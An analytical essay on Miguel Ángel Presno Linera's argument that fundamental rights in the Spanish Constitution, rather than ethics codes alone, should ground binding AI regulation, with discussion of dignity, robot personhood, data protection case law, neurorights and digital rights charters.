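# Miguel Ángel Presno Linera on human dignity and fundamental rights as the basis for regulating AI

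## What does Presno Linera argue, and what part does human dignity play?

Miguel Ángel Presno Linera is a Spanish professor of constitutional law at the University of Oviedo. He argues that artificial intelligence affects nearly all the rights guaranteed by the Spanish Constitution, so public authorities must regulate it with binding law, not just ethical guidance. He approaches AI through a general theory of fundamental rights, which he developed with five colleagues in a 2004 book and later applied to AI. The theory covers who holds these rights, whom they bind, what they protect and how people enforce them.

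Presno Linera (2022) gives the shortest full statement of his argument in the article *Teoría general de los derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, where he goes through the general theory of fundamental rights part by part and asks what AI changes in each. He called the article a first approximation and expanded it into a 144-page book, *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* (2022), with a long chapter on particular rights, from personal liberty to welfare benefits. In *La propuesta de «Ley de inteligencia artificial» europea*, Presno Linera (2023) followed the proposal for the AI Act, an EU regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk, through the EU legislature.

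His most recent statement appears in *Encuesta sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos fundamentales* (2025), by Aba, Balaguer and colleagues, a survey in which seven constitutional lawyers gave written answers to six questions from the journal *Teoría y Realidad Constitucional*. The journal asked how AI affects fundamental rights in general, how it affects democratic processes, and whether it changes the way lawyers conceive of rights. It also asked whether the Constitution needs new rights, whether rights need new safeguards, and what the respondents thought of the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The journal chose the respondents for their expertise (though José Tudela says he has none), so agreement among the seven doesn't measure opinion in the profession. But they all answered the same questions, so it is fairly easy to see where Presno Linera differs from his colleagues.

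### Law rather than ethics alone

In the Spanish system, a fundamental right is one that the constitution itself guarantees, so it binds parliament as well as the administration and the courts. Presno Linera adds that special remedies are among the most characteristic features of fundamental rights but do not make a right fundamental.

He takes the claim that AI affects almost all of these rights from a 2018 Council of Europe study on algorithms. His own list covers liberty and fair trial, privacy and data protection, expression, assembly and the right to strike, non-discrimination, access to public services, and political participation. In the 2025 survey he extends it to constitutional principles that are not fundamental rights, such as environmental protection (data centres use enormous amounts of water and electricity) and consumer protection. His colleagues largely agree that the range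 of affected rights is broad. Francisco Balaguer, of the University of Granada, finds it difficult to name a right that AI systems could not affect. Cotino Hueso (2025), in *Encuesta*, his own copy of his survey answers, counts up to twenty-one rights in a single recital of the AI Act. But a system can "affect" a right by making it easier to exercise as well as by destroying it, and one cannot infer what kind of rule AI needs from the length of the list.

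Presno Linera bases the case for binding law on the rule of law. He distinguishes a broad principle of legality, under which public power is subject to legal norms of some kind, from a narrower one, under which parliament must regulate the matter by statute. AI has to satisfy both, and he says the main challenge is to bring its development, deployment and use under legal provisions and not merely ethical dictates. In the book review *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, Pérez García (2023) finds the same demand in the book, almost word for word.

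In the article he also lists matters for which Spain still lacked genuine legal rules in 2022, including the transparency of algorithms, effective means against bias, police and judicial use of AI, remote biometric identification, liability, the duties of developers, appeals against automated decisions, military uses, self-driving vehicles and a national supervisory authority. The Spanish government's 2021 Digital Rights Charter does not fill the gap because it has no legal force. Portugal's parliament, by contrast, enacted its own charter as a statute, which requires that people be told of algorithmic decisions that significantly affect them and be able to appeal, and that the decisions be open to audit.

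Presno Linera still takes ethics seriously. In 2023 he took up questions that the EU's advisory group on ethics in science had asked five years earlier, including who is responsible when a system produces unwanted results and how society can stop companies or parties from using mass data to manipulate people's decisions. He thought these were good questions that now required legal answers. He does not want strict law for every use of AI, and he cites with approval the European Parliament's position that regulation should be stricter where the risk is greater.

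Presno Linera explicitly bases his case for law over well-designed professional codes on the precautionary principle, which applies where someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect but science cannot yet determine the risk with enough certainty. He finds the principle in EU legislation and in Article 18.4 of the Spanish Constitution, which since 1978 has required the legislature to limit the use of computing to protect honour, privacy and the full exercise of rights. He notes that another Spanish jurist, Daniel García San José, would give up the distinction between binding and non-binding rules for international regulation in fields as complex as this one. Unfortunately, he does not discuss this view further, although it is the most direct objection to his thesis that he mentions.

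He gives a better reason at the end of the 2022 article, where he recalls the French Declaration of 1789 and remarks that recognising rights is worth nothing without instruments that make them effective. This seems to be the real basis of his argument. A person whose benefit claim an algorithm has rejected can rely on a statute or a constitutional right in court, but not on a code of ethics.

### How much work dignity does

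Article 10.1 of the Spanish Constitution makes the dignity of the person a foundation of political order and social peace, along with the person's inviolable rights and the free development of personality. Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights declares dignity inviolable and requires that it be respected and protected. Dignity is the first right in the Charter, but in the Spanish Constitution it comes before the list of rights. The Constitutional Court does not accept dignity by itself as a ground for *amparo*, the complaint through which individuals defend their fundamental rights before that court.

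European institutions often invoke dignity when they write about AI, but Presno Linera draws no conclusion from it in his 2022 article. The word appears in a quotation from a resolution of October 2020, in which the European Parliament asked that any new framework for AI respect the Charter and so pursue human dignity, autonomy, the prevention of harm, fairness, inclusion, transparency and several other aims. He quotes the passage in his section on whom rights bind, as evidence that AI should intensify the duties of public authorities and companies.

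The book's third chapter follows the article heading by heading but adds one section, on AI, human dignity and the free development of personality (pages 103 to 107 in the table of contents). In *Derechos Fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, another review of the book, Gulías Piñeiro (2024) summarises its idea of dignity as an invulnerable minimum that must survive whatever limits AI places on the enjoyment of individual rights. On this view, AI systems may enhance human capacities, but never in a way that shows contempt for the esteem a person deserves as a human being.

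The formula comes from the Constitutional Court, which used it in judgment STC 120/1990, on the force-feeding of prisoners on hunger strike. A legislature may limit most rights if it has a good enough reason, but no reason justifies reducing them below the minimum that dignity requires. The book therefore uses dignity to limit how far rights can be restricted. This is the role the court had already given it, and the account takes up about four pages.

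In the abstract of the 2023 article, Presno Linera describes the EU's project as a set of rules meant to make AI compatible with human dignity and individual autonomy, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This reports the EU's aim, so it doesn't show a larger commitment to dignity on his part, and dignity is again one of several values. The survey gave him room to say more, since its first question was about AI's effect on rights in general and its third was about the doctrine of rights itself. He answers both at some length without mentioning dignity. He even discusses software that infers workers' emotions, an obvious candidate for an argument from dignity. Against it he cites the AI Act's ban on such systems in the workplace, along with the rights to demonstrate, to join a union and to strike, whose exercise employers could use AI to predict.

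Presno Linera accepts dignity as a minimum standard and reports it as an aim of European regulation, but he does not offer a theory of it. His argument relies on the individual rights.

Others in the survey say more. Ana Aba, of the University of A Coruña, writes that mass use of personal data, disproportionate surveillance and opaque systems strongly affect dignity and weaken personal autonomy. Tudela describes fundamental rights as instruments for making dignity effective. The fullest account comes from Lorenzo Cotino, professor at the University of Valencia, who thinks that the response to AI must partly go back to principles, "beyond the usual rhetoric". Cotino Hueso gives dignity these tasks, some of which it shares with the objective dimension of rights (the duty of public authorities to protect rights even when nobody has sued):

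- It sets limits, by helping lawyers to determine when a technology has crossed a legal or ethical line.
- It guides the interpretation of existing rights when AI makes their content out of date, and if necessary it can justify new ones.
- It supports new legislation and case law, as well as new supervisory bodies.
- It justifies public intervention in every branch of law, including consumer, private and competition law.
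- It gives legal cover to a constitutional duty of technological progress and to social aims such as sustainability.
- It may protect future generations, or humanity in general, against the risks of AI.

He connects these arguments to Article 10.1, which he sees as a continuing reason to adapt rights and their safeguards to new threats.

Cotino's account is more ambitious than anything in Presno Linera, but it lists uses of dignity and does not yet provide a test. He does not explain how a court would recognise the line that a technology must not cross, and he gives no case that dignity would decide but a listed right would not. Dignity supports both promoting AI and restricting it, so it cannot settle a dispute between the two without a further rule. He himself concludes that rights already in the Constitution cover mental privacy.

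Presno Linera's main thesis does not need such an account. The Constitution binds parliament to data protection and equality whether or not anyone can explain what the two have in common, and a judge who faces a discriminatory benefits algorithm can apply the prohibition of discrimination. Working from the catalogue of rights also has a practical advantage in Spain, because an *amparo* complaint cannot rest on dignity alone. The catalogue helps much less when somebody proposes to change it, or to change who holds the rights in it, because it does not state why anyone holds them.

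### Who can hold rights

Presno Linera uses positive law to determine who holds fundamental rights. Only someone with legal personality can hold them. The Constitution does not fix when personality begins, but he ties its beginning to birth and its end to death. Embryos and foetuses are goods that the Constitution protects, but they do not hold rights. After a death, the heirs may exercise certain claims concerning the deceased's honour or privacy, though only under ordinary statute.

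Presno Linera argues that technology does not change a person's status as a holder of rights between birth and death. A person whom medicine has altered with artificial genes keeps that status, "as long as things do not change legally", and so does a cyborg, a human being with cybernetic parts. His example is the artist Neil Harbisson, who had an electronic eye fitted to his head in 2004. The British government refused to renew Harbisson's passport because of the device. Harbisson campaigned, arguing that it was part of his body and an extension of his senses, and he got a passport with the eye in the photograph. The case is a modest precedent because it concerned a foreign government's rules on photographs.

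Holding a right does not entitle the cyborg to every advantage. Presno Linera thinks an applicant for a public post who had artificially increased her memory, concentration or sight would undermine the equal conditions the Constitution requires, unless everyone could have the same enhancements and the rules of the competition allowed them. Pérez García objects that training and study are artificial too, so by this reasoning the lazy could complain about the disciplined. That objection works against anyone who thinks artificial improvement is wrong in itself, but Presno Linera is concerned with access, since anyone may study and few could buy the implant. He would still have to explain why unequal access to expensive private tutors does not raise the same problem.

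Presno Linera then turns to robot rights. His book's epigraph is the exchange in *2001: A Space Odyssey* about whether the computer HAL has real emotions, but the article treats the question as a legal one. Following the lawyer Jacob Turner, he observes that people once dismissed animal rights as they now dismiss robot rights. Animals have since gained a middle position in Spanish law. They hold no rights, but since 2021 the Civil Code has described them as sentient living beings, and the rules on things apply to them only as far as their nature allows.

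Presno Linera sorts the possible answers with a scheme borrowed from David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology. Gunkel starts from David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be, and asks whether robots can have rights and whether they should.

| Can they? | Should they? | The position |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Robots are not capable of being full subjects of rights and never will be, so nobody should treat them as such. |
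| Yes | Yes | Present robots do not qualify, but once machines acquire new capacities it will make sense to consider their rights. |
| Yes | No | Engineers could build an AI that met the usual criteria, but that makes it neither necessary nor desirable to do so. |
| No | Yes | Robots lack the properties of full moral persons, and people should nonetheless grant them some moral or even legal status. |

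Presno Linera says that under the Spanish Constitution, a robot is not currently equivalent to a natural person and cannot hold fundamental rights on that basis. He does not choose among the positions in the table.

Fundamental rights can also have another basis, because companies and associations hold some of them without being human. The Constitution has no general clause on this, unlike Germany's, but it mentions groups such as religious communities and trade unions. The Constitutional Court extends to legal persons the rights they can by their nature exercise. A company can go to court, and the Court has recognised its right to honour and the inviolability of its premises. It has no right to life or to vote, and the Court has denied it a right to privacy. Even its premises are less protected than a home, since the protection covers only the spaces the company needs to run its business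 undisturbed. If the law can construct a holder of rights in this piecemeal way, it could in principle construct an electronic one.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to study, among other options, a specific legal personality for robots in the long term, so that at least the most complex autonomous ones might count as "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. In October 2020 it took the opposite view, that AI did not need legal personality. It reasoned that harm from an AI system almost always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with it, and that if opacity makes the particular human decision impossible to trace, the law can hold liable the people along the value chain who create, maintain or control the risk. Presno Linera reads the change as a move from Gunkel's "can and should" to "can but should not".

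The labels fit only loosely, because both resolutions dealt with who pays for damage. An electronic person in the 2017 sense would have had a duty to pay compensation long before it had any rights. In 2020 Parliament found that civil liability could work without treating robots as subjects of rights, but it did not concede that they could be such subjects. Presno Linera documents Parliament's retreat from a proposal about damages, which leaves the question of rights roughly where it was.

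Tudela, who directs the series in which the book appeared, expects that question to become pressing soon. In the survey he mentions a humanoid robot's painting that sold at auction for more than a million euros, and asks who should get the money and whether such robots have feelings. Presno Linera's position gives him little basis for answering either way. Pérez García quotes a passage in which Presno Linera calls the legal concept of a person "a mere creation of the legal order itself". Pérez García accepts this and draws a conclusion that Presno Linera does not: since AI may come to take part in legal dealings, it might be convenient to give it legal personality, even if it is metaphysically no more than an inert substance. Anyone who objects on grounds other than convenience would have to say what human beings have that a useful legal construct lacks, and a developed account of dignity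 would be the obvious place to look.

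## How do the rights in the Spanish Constitution bind automated systems?

Under the Spanish Constitution, duties fall on the people and institutions that commission an automated system, build it or act on its results, and on the parliament that makes rules for them. The system itself has no duties. After dealing with who holds a right, Presno Linera therefore asks whom the right binds, what it protects, what powers it gives the holder and how the holder can enforce them.

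### Whom the rights bind

Article 9.1 subjects citizens and public authorities to the Constitution and the rest of the legal order. The public authorities include parliament, the government, the administration, the courts, regional and local institutions, and the bodies of the EU. State-owned businesses and holders of public-service concessions are also included, but only when they exercise public powers. The prohibition of discrimination therefore still binds a council that lets software decide who gets housing benefit, even if the council bought the software from a company. Presno Linera cites a European Parliament resolution of October 2020, under which outsourcing must not endanger fundamental rights.

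It is harder to determine how these rights bind private companies. Article 9.1 mentions citizens, so it applies to private parties in some way, but Presno Linera leaves open whether it binds them directly or only through statutes and judges' interpretation of those statutes. He also leaves open whether private parties must only refrain from harm or must also act to prevent it. He says the answer depends on the particular relationship, since private parties are not all in the same position. He expects rights to have some effect between private parties, especially in employment and consumer matters.

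Presno Linera is clearer about what companies should do than about why the Constitution obliges them to do it. He argues that employers should tell workers before they introduce AI. Consumers should know when they are dealing with an AI system, be able to seek human review, and have ways to resist personalised pricing, which can conceal discriminatory rates. Developers and users of AI should be responsible for their omissions as well as their actions. Much of this comes from non-binding European Parliament resolutions. In the 2025 survey he could also cite binding law, namely the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and the EU's 2024 directive on platform work. He agreed with Adrián Todolí, another Spanish professor, that protections against algorithmic excess should apply to every firm that controls its staff by algorithm, not just to platforms. A warehouse worker outside the platform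 sector can already rely on the emotion ban and general data protection law, but not on the directive. It is unclear how much protection the Constitution would add against a private employer.

### Two dimensions, three kinds of duty

In this theory, every fundamental right gives a person a claim to assert against others (its subjective dimension) and obliges public authorities to protect the right throughout the legal order (its objective dimension). The distinction goes back to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Lüth* judgment of 1958, and the Spanish Constitutional Court adopted it in 1981.

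Presno Linera holds that AI, at least in its present state, has not essentially transformed the subjective dimension of fundamental rights. A person has the same claim to see or correct her data whether a clerk or a model processes them, and AI may even help her exercise her rights. But AI deeply affects the objective dimension, because authorities must now do much more to keep such claims effective. He repeated this in 2025 and named three tasks: assessing high-risk systems before deployment, teaching the public enough about AI to control it democratically, and reforming the statutes that develop particular rights.

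The first half of this claim is less secure than the second. Presno Linera himself argues that people who don't know about the processing of their data have no real power over that data, and that without this power there is no genuine right. That sounds like an essential change in the subjective dimension. The two statements are compatible if the legal claim is intact but the conditions for using it have got worse, which would also explain why the extra work falls on the state. Even then, the legal claim is of little use to someone who has no way of knowing when to make it.

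Presno Linera derives more specific duties from Article 1.1, which makes Spain a social and democratic state under the rule of law. Among other things, the rule of law requires parliament to use an organic law, passed by an absolute majority of the Congress, when AI applications affect who holds a fundamental right, the elementary powers that make it up, its basic safeguards against public interference or its precise limits.

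The rule of law also requires that courts be able to review the administration's use of AI. Presno Linera gives the example of the Spanish Tax Agency, whose strategic plan for 2020–2023 proposed to finish automating its procedures. The agency expected this to free staff for more valuable work and guarantee uniform treatment of taxpayers. Uniformity is a benefit as long as the system works correctly, but a system that misapplies the law will repeat the same error for every taxpayer.

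Lorenzo Cotino says in the survey that courts in the Netherlands, Germany, France, Slovakia and Wales have stopped the use of automated systems because the law behind them was inadequate. He adds that some of the foreign rules that were struck down had far stronger safeguards than those governing mass data processing by the Spanish tax, social security and labour inspection authorities. If he is right, some systems already in use would fail Presno Linera's test.

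Article 9.2 requires public authorities to promote the conditions for real freedom and equality and to make it easier for citizens to take part in political life. Presno Linera concludes that digital technology should help citizens debate with their representatives, and that authorities must secure a minimum of equality in elections and transparency about campaign spending, messages and the algorithms behind digital advertising. He is unenthusiastic about electronic voting and doesn't expect it to increase participation much in Spain, although he thinks postal voting has serious defects. According to Gulías Piñeiro, he also worries in his book that control over information about people's identity and behaviour could upset the balance of power in a democracy.

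The social state has to pursue real equality, so it must stop AI from entrenching bias. Presno Linera accepts that human decisions are biased too, but he argues that a biased system can affect many more people than a prejudiced official, with no check comparable to the social pressure that may restrain the official. The social state must also pay for training and equipment, because otherwise part of the population has no effective access to the digital world.

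These principles guide parliament but rarely determine how far a law must go. For example, one cannot work out from Article 1.1 how much of an advertising algorithm a party must disclose. The principles become more useful when attached to a particular right.

### What a right protects, and with what powers

The object of a right is what it guarantees. For some rights, this is a sphere of life, such as privacy, or a kind of conduct, such as expressing an opinion, and the holder may choose freely within it. For other rights, the object is a duty of public authorities not to intrude, for example into people's homes and private communications.

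Presno Linera's clearest example of what AI can do to the object of a right is data protection. Someone agrees to share two or three pieces of data that seem irrelevant. The recipient combines them with a much larger set, which yields new data about her that she could not have foreseen. Presno Linera calls these "baby data". Her consent was genuine, but it covered only the original data. She can't correct or delete the new data because she doesn't know they exist. AI can also reveal whom an anonymous record describes, so even data sets without personal data become a risk.

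Stricter rules on consent would not solve this. The Tribunal Constitucional, Spain's Constitutional Court, has explained that under Spanish law consent alone already does not permit processing whose main purpose is to identify a person's ideology, religion or sexual orientation. But this rule depends on the purpose of the processing, and a system built to sell shoes may reveal someone's politics as a by-product.

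Automated systems can threaten other rights in similar ways. Software can track people through social networks and sort them by the demonstrations they are likely to attend. In theory, the authorities could use predictions of unrest to detain people before they gather. Programs that predict reoffending may give different results for men and women, or for nationals and foreigners.

The content of a right consists of the legal powers its holder can use to defend what the right protects, and the corresponding duties of others. Presno Linera distinguishes three techniques the law can use. It can widen a permission, so that people may use AI tools when they express themselves, assemble or demonstrate. It can prohibit a practice, such as real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with narrow exceptions like the search for a missing child. He would also consider prohibiting public authorities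 from making decisions about a person's liberty solely through automated processing of known or predicted characteristics. Finally, the law can require an authority, or sometimes a private party, to supply a service, make a good available or pass a particular set of rules. He thinks highly sensitive data, such as political opinions, must be protected by a specific statute with especially strong safeguards.

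These examples don't all have the same constitutional support. He takes the biometric ban and its exceptions from the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, and a judge could hardly have derived the same list from the Spanish Constitution alone. A Spanish judgment does, however, support the duty to legislate on political opinions.

### Judgment 76/2019

In December 2018 the Spanish parliament added an Article 58 bis to the electoral law. Under its first paragraph, political parties could rely on the public interest to collect personal data on people's political opinions as part of their electoral activities only if there were adequate safeguards, but it did not specify these safeguards. The wording closely follows a recital of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but that regulation requires a member state that permits such processing to establish the safeguards.

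The Ombudsman challenged the paragraph. Counsel for the State replied that the paragraph was meant to make democracy work better and that the safeguards already existed in the EU regulation, the Spanish data protection statute and a circular from the Spanish Data Protection Agency. On 22 May 2019 the Tribunal Constitucional declared the paragraph unconstitutional and void.

The Court found three violations of Article 18.4, the source of the right to data protection, in connection with Article 53.1. Under Article 53.1 only a statute may regulate the exercise of fundamental rights, and the statute must respect their essential content. Parliament had failed to do three things:

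- It had not specified the purpose of the collection, beyond a general mention of the public interest.
- It had not set the limits and conditions, for example which sources the parties could use and what they could do with the data.
- It had not laid down the safeguards itself.

Presno Linera stresses that each violation was independent of the others and that only the legislature could remedy them. Jove Villares (2021), in *La inconstitucional habilitación a los partidos políticos para recabar datos*, likewise traces the ruling to three violations of data protection. Parliament had to adapt the protection to the new use of data, adding specific safeguards to the general ones and stricter conditions where necessary, and an agency circular could not replace that legislation.

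Presno Linera's method fits the case fairly easily. Every person whose opinions a party might record holds the right. It binds parliament, whose statute was at issue, and also affects the parties. The Tribunal Constitucional refused to treat them as mere private associations, because they are a fundamental instrument of political participation and perform a certain public function. This reasoning was enough for the case, but it doesn't tell us how the same right would bind a data broker or a social network. The object of the right is control over one's own data, which here belongs to a category that deserves special protection. Its content includes the power to know who holds the data and to object, and in this case it also requires an adequate statute. The Ombudsman enforced the right by bringing the challenge, so no voter had to prove that a party had profiled her.

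The case has limited use as a precedent for AI. Without the new paragraph, the collection would have been illegal under both EU and Spanish law, so when the Court struck the paragraph down, the general prohibition applied again and immediately protected voters. But many uses of AI are not prohibited. If parliament neglects to regulate them, the Court has no statute to annul, and it is hard to see what would force parliament to act.

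The ruling also left the second paragraph of Article 58 bis in place because the Ombudsman had not challenged it. That paragraph lets parties use personal data from web pages and other public sources for political activities during the election period. This data may well include posts and comments from which software could infer opinions.

### AI in elections

Presno Linera returned to elections in the 2025 survey and called AI's effect on them more a revolution than a modernisation. Campaigns become cheaper and can address each voter personally. Recommendation systems can also put people in "filter bubbles", where they see only what confirms their views. He concedes that the influence of filter bubbles and selective disinformation is hard to measure, but thinks finely targeted messages matter more in closer contests. Cotino says that nobody has yet proved with complete reliability that disinformation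 decided a particular election.

Presno Linera's practical example is Romania. By his account, the Romanian Constitutional Court first confirmed the first round of the presidential election, then annulled it on 5 December 2024. He says it did so because it had learned of interference through social platforms, especially TikTok, involving thousands of fake accounts and unlabelled political advertising. The court in fact ruled on 6 December and annulled the whole electoral process, so the election had to start again. The example is weaker than it seems, because fake accounts and unlabelled advertisements don't require advanced AI, and the annulment shows that the court thought the process was compromised but doesn't establish how many votes the interference changed. Presno Linera himself describes the capacity it illustrates as "at least theoretical".

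The AI Act already deals with some manipulative and election-related systems, but Presno Linera also wants specific rules in Spain's general electoral law, and his proposal doesn't depend on the Romanian case. The rules should establish which uses of AI are lawful in a campaign, which are infringements or electoral crimes, and what powers the electoral authorities have to protect transparency and equality. A 2022 Spanish Supreme Court ruling gives good support to the last point. In a case about a social network that had suspended a party's account during an election, the court called the rules on the electoral administration's supervisory powers unsatisfactory, partly because there were so few of them. Such a law would also be the natural place to add what parliament left out in 2018.

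### Enforcement and collective harm

Presno Linera divides the guarantees of rights into institutional and judicial ones. The first institution is the Ombudsman, which supervises every public administration with fundamental rights as the main standard. Data protection authorities, in Spain and at EU level, do more specialised work. In the courts, a person may use the ordinary procedure for any of the rights in Articles 14 to 38. For those in Articles 14 to 30, they may also use a faster special procedure, and may combine the two. For some rights, they can finally bring an *amparo* complaint to the Constitutional Court.

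Presno Linera relies on the Ombudsman's traditional powers to investigate and to make demands of the administration. He doesn't discuss in this context the office's power to challenge a statute directly, which appears from Judgment 76/2019 to be a stronger instrument.

In the 2025 survey, Presno Linera answered that the existing judicial safeguards are sufficient, although judges may need some training in AI. But he favoured new institutions, because AI affects many rights besides data protection and the existing agencies cover only some of them. He approved of the EU's new AI bodies and of the Spanish AI supervision agency, which the government created by decree in August 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. He also supported assessing the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before anyone uses them, to prevent violations.

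Cotino sees a deeper difficulty. He argues that lawyers inherited from Roman law the idea of a right as one holder's interest against outside interference, while AI often harms groups or the structure of democratic society. He compares this social damage to environmental damage. Suppose a benefits system wrongly rejects slightly more applicants from one district than from the others. The wrong appears only in the totals. Each rejected applicant sees a single refusal, which may look reasonable, and so has no reason to use even a sound right to appeal.

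The objective dimension answers a good part of this objection. It obliges authorities to look for such patterns whether or not anyone complains, and in 2019 it protected all voters at once. Cotino also looks to it for a solution, so he and Presno Linera disagree less than the objection suggests. The assessments that both support would have to consider the groups a system may affect, and a competent assessor should notice the district.

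But an authority can neglect a duty unnoticed when nobody has to invoke it. The Ombudsman may decide not to act, and because the office supervises public administration, it has little power over a company's recruitment software or news feed. Cotino therefore wants stronger protection for collective interests, modelled on collective consumer actions and public consultation. He also wants supervisors with real independence, which he doubts the Spanish agency has. Presno Linera notes that anyone with a legitimate interest may use the ordinary procedure, which might include some associations, but he does not develop the idea. If parliament gave groups a claim of their own, it would change the subjective dimension, the part of the theory that he says AI has left essentially unchanged.

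## Are existing rights enough, or are new digital rights needed?

A right for groups to sue over an algorithm's pattern of errors would be new, but Spanish lawyers use "new right" to mean three different things. A court can read a new power into a right that the Constitution already contains, Parliament can create a right by statute, or an amendment can add one to the Constitution. In practice, these differ mainly in who can take the right away. Parliament can repeal a statutory right whenever it has the votes, but it can't repeal a constitutional one, and a new reading lasts only as long as the Constitutional Court keeps to it.

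A right can also move from one category to another. The Constitution doesn't mention the right to be forgotten, which lets people stop old information about them from appearing in online searches. In June 2018 the Constitutional Court recognized it as part of the right to data protection, and in December parliament included it in Organic Law 3/2018. The right to data protection began as an interpretation of Article 18.4, the Constitution's clause on computing.

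### Presno Linera's answers in 2022 and 2025

In his 2022 article, Presno Linera writes that digital technology can generate important new powers, which lawyers may interpret as part of what existing rights protect and which parliament may write into the statutes that develop those rights. He adds that it may even create a need to amend the Constitution, but he doesn't say how to tell when interpretation is no longer enough. His one example of constitutional change is neurorights, which would protect brain activity, mental privacy and free will from neurotechnology. Chile began to recognise them in its constitution in 2021.

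In the 2025 survey by Aba and colleagues, Presno Linera replied that the spread of AI will bring no substantial constitutional change in the object or content of rights, although it affects both the powers they guarantee and the ways of asserting them. Asked whether the Constitution needs a new right, he said no. He thinks the present catalogue of rights is worded abstractly and openly enough to cope with the risks of AI "at least for the moment", but that new legislation is still necessary.

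This is consistent with his position in 2022, when he said only that constitutional change might become necessary. But in 2025 he uses neurorights to illustrate why Spain's constitution doesn't have to change, after using them in 2022 as an example of how a constitution might have to.

### Neurorights

The list of neurorights that Presno Linera discusses comes from the NeuroRights Initiative, a campaign that began at Columbia University's neurotechnology centre. In May 2022 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an initiative on the same five rights and to promote them at the United Nations. In the 2025 survey he finds a place for each of them in the Spanish Constitution:

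| Proposed neuroright | Existing protection, according to Presno Linera |
|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Personal privacy and data protection (Article 18) |
| Personal identity | Physical and moral integrity, and freedom of ideology (Articles 15 and 16) |
| Free will | Free development of personality (Article 10.1), as it appears in moral integrity, ideology, expression and political participation (Articles 15, 16, 20 and 23) |
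| Fair access to mental enhancement | Non-discrimination (Article 14) |
| Protection against bias | Non-discrimination (Article 14) |

The comparison works well for mental privacy and bias. It is weaker for free will, because Article 10.1 can't support an *amparo* complaint on its own, so a person would have to show that the interference also violated one of the other rights. A device that influenced somebody's shopping without hurting her or affecting her political opinions would be a difficult case, though a court might well interpret the right to moral integrity broadly enough to cover it.

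The Constitution covers fair access to enhancement less well than the other proposed neurorights. The campaign wants the whole population to benefit from neurotechnology. Article 14 would stop a public hospital from refusing an implant to women, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to provide one to people who can't afford it. There may be good reasons to keep such an entitlement out of a constitution. But Presno Linera claims that the Constitution already protects what neurorights would add, and it protects only part of what this one would add.

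The Chilean amendment of October 2021 is also more modest than its reputation. It requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their physical and psychic integrity. A statute must regulate the use of technology on people and protect, in particular, brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment doesn't use the word "neurorights". Much of it instructs the legislature to act, as Article 18.4 of Spain's 1978 Constitution did.

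The Chilean Supreme Court applied the amended text in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The headset recorded his brain activity, and Emotiv stored the data. The court found that the company had violated both his psychic integrity and his privacy, and ordered it to delete the data.

Supporters of neurorights can fairly say that the new clause required the judges to take brain data seriously. But the Chilean constitution protected privacy long before 2021, so the ruling doesn't establish that Girardi needed the amendment to win. In Spain, a user in his position could probably get the same result under EU data protection law, which already gives people a right to have their data erased. Lorenzo Cotino thinks Chile's neurorights are mostly noise, although he says in the 2025 survey that they have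 prompted some more interesting interpretation by the country's court. He prefers detailed legislation, such as the proposals made in Mexico since July 2024. Presno Linera's answer discusses Chile's constitutional text but not the Emotiv ruling.

### Charters and statutes

The Spanish government's Digital Rights Charter of July 2021 covers far more than neurotechnology, but Presno Linera describes it as a text "without any legal value". According to its introduction, the Charter aims to outline existing rights for digital settings and describe auxiliary ones, not to create new fundamental rights. Some of its provisions would be useful if they were binding, such as those letting people ask for human intervention in automated decisions and challenge the result. Cotino points out that the Charter goes further here than EU data protection law, which covers only decisions that are "solely" automated.

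Serrano Maillo (2025), in *La necesaria garantía constitucional de los derechos digitales*, compares the Charter to a Spanish child's letter asking the Three Kings for presents, but still thinks it a helpful guide for legislators. Professor De la Quadra-Salcedo, who coordinated the Charter, hoped it would start a process that might lead to a new organic law or even a constitutional amendment. Díez Estella and Oliver García (2023), in *La nueva Carta de Derechos Digitales en España*, quote his warning against treating technology as a new source of rights. He holds that rights come from human dignity and that only the changes they undergo in a digital society are new. Presno Linera reaches a similar conclusion from the wording of the constitution's catalogue of rights, without relying on dignity.

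Organic Law 3/2018 is legally binding, and its Title X lists rights such as net neutrality, universal internet access, disconnection from work and a digital will. Serrano Maillo finds that some of these copy older rights, some update older ideas, and only a few are new. Net neutrality is the clearest example of a new right, since it made no sense before the internet. She still wants the constitution to protect digital rights, because digital technology has created needs and vulnerabilities that require separate treatment.

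In the 2025 survey, Cotino makes the more practical criticism that the digital rights in the 2018 law had neither the symbolic force of constitutional rank nor enough detailed regulation to make a tangible difference. This is a reasonable complaint about the vaguer rights in the list, and hardly any of them deal with algorithmic decisions. But it is harsh on a law that includes the right to be forgotten, which people do use against search engines.

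Portugal's Law 27/2021, the binding charter that Presno Linera cites, sets rules for algorithmic decisions, applies older freedoms to the digital world and protects people against abusive tracking of their location. But it requires algorithmic decisions to be open to audit "in the terms provided by law", so the practical value of that guarantee depends on other legislation. And as Francisco Balaguer says, such charters can't rank above a statute without constitutional reform.

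### Which of the missing rules now exist

Presno Linera's larger complaint in 2022 was that neither the 2018 law nor the Charter set binding rules on AI. Parliament and the EU have since filled many of the gaps. Sánchez Barrilao (2026), in *Constitucionalizar la inteligencia artificial*, describes developments in liability and national security, and Cotino covers several of the other subjects in the 2025 survey.

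| Missing in 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic transparency and duties of developers and users | The AI Act imposes both, mainly for high-risk systems, with duties that take effect in stages. |
| Remote biometric identification | The AI Act restricts real-time use by police in public spaces. |
| Remedies against automated decisions | EU data protection law already covered fully automated decisions. The AI Act adds a complaint procedure and a right to an explanation in some cases. |
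| Measures against bias | A Spanish equality statute, Law 15/2022, says that authorities "will promote" assessments of discriminatory bias. The AI Act adds stricter duties for high-risk systems. |
| Liability | The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. The general directive on defective products remains, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it. |
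| A national supervisory authority | Spain has had one since 2023. |
| Defence and national security | The AI Act excludes both. The Spanish government's draft AI law of March 2025 doesn't fill the gap. |

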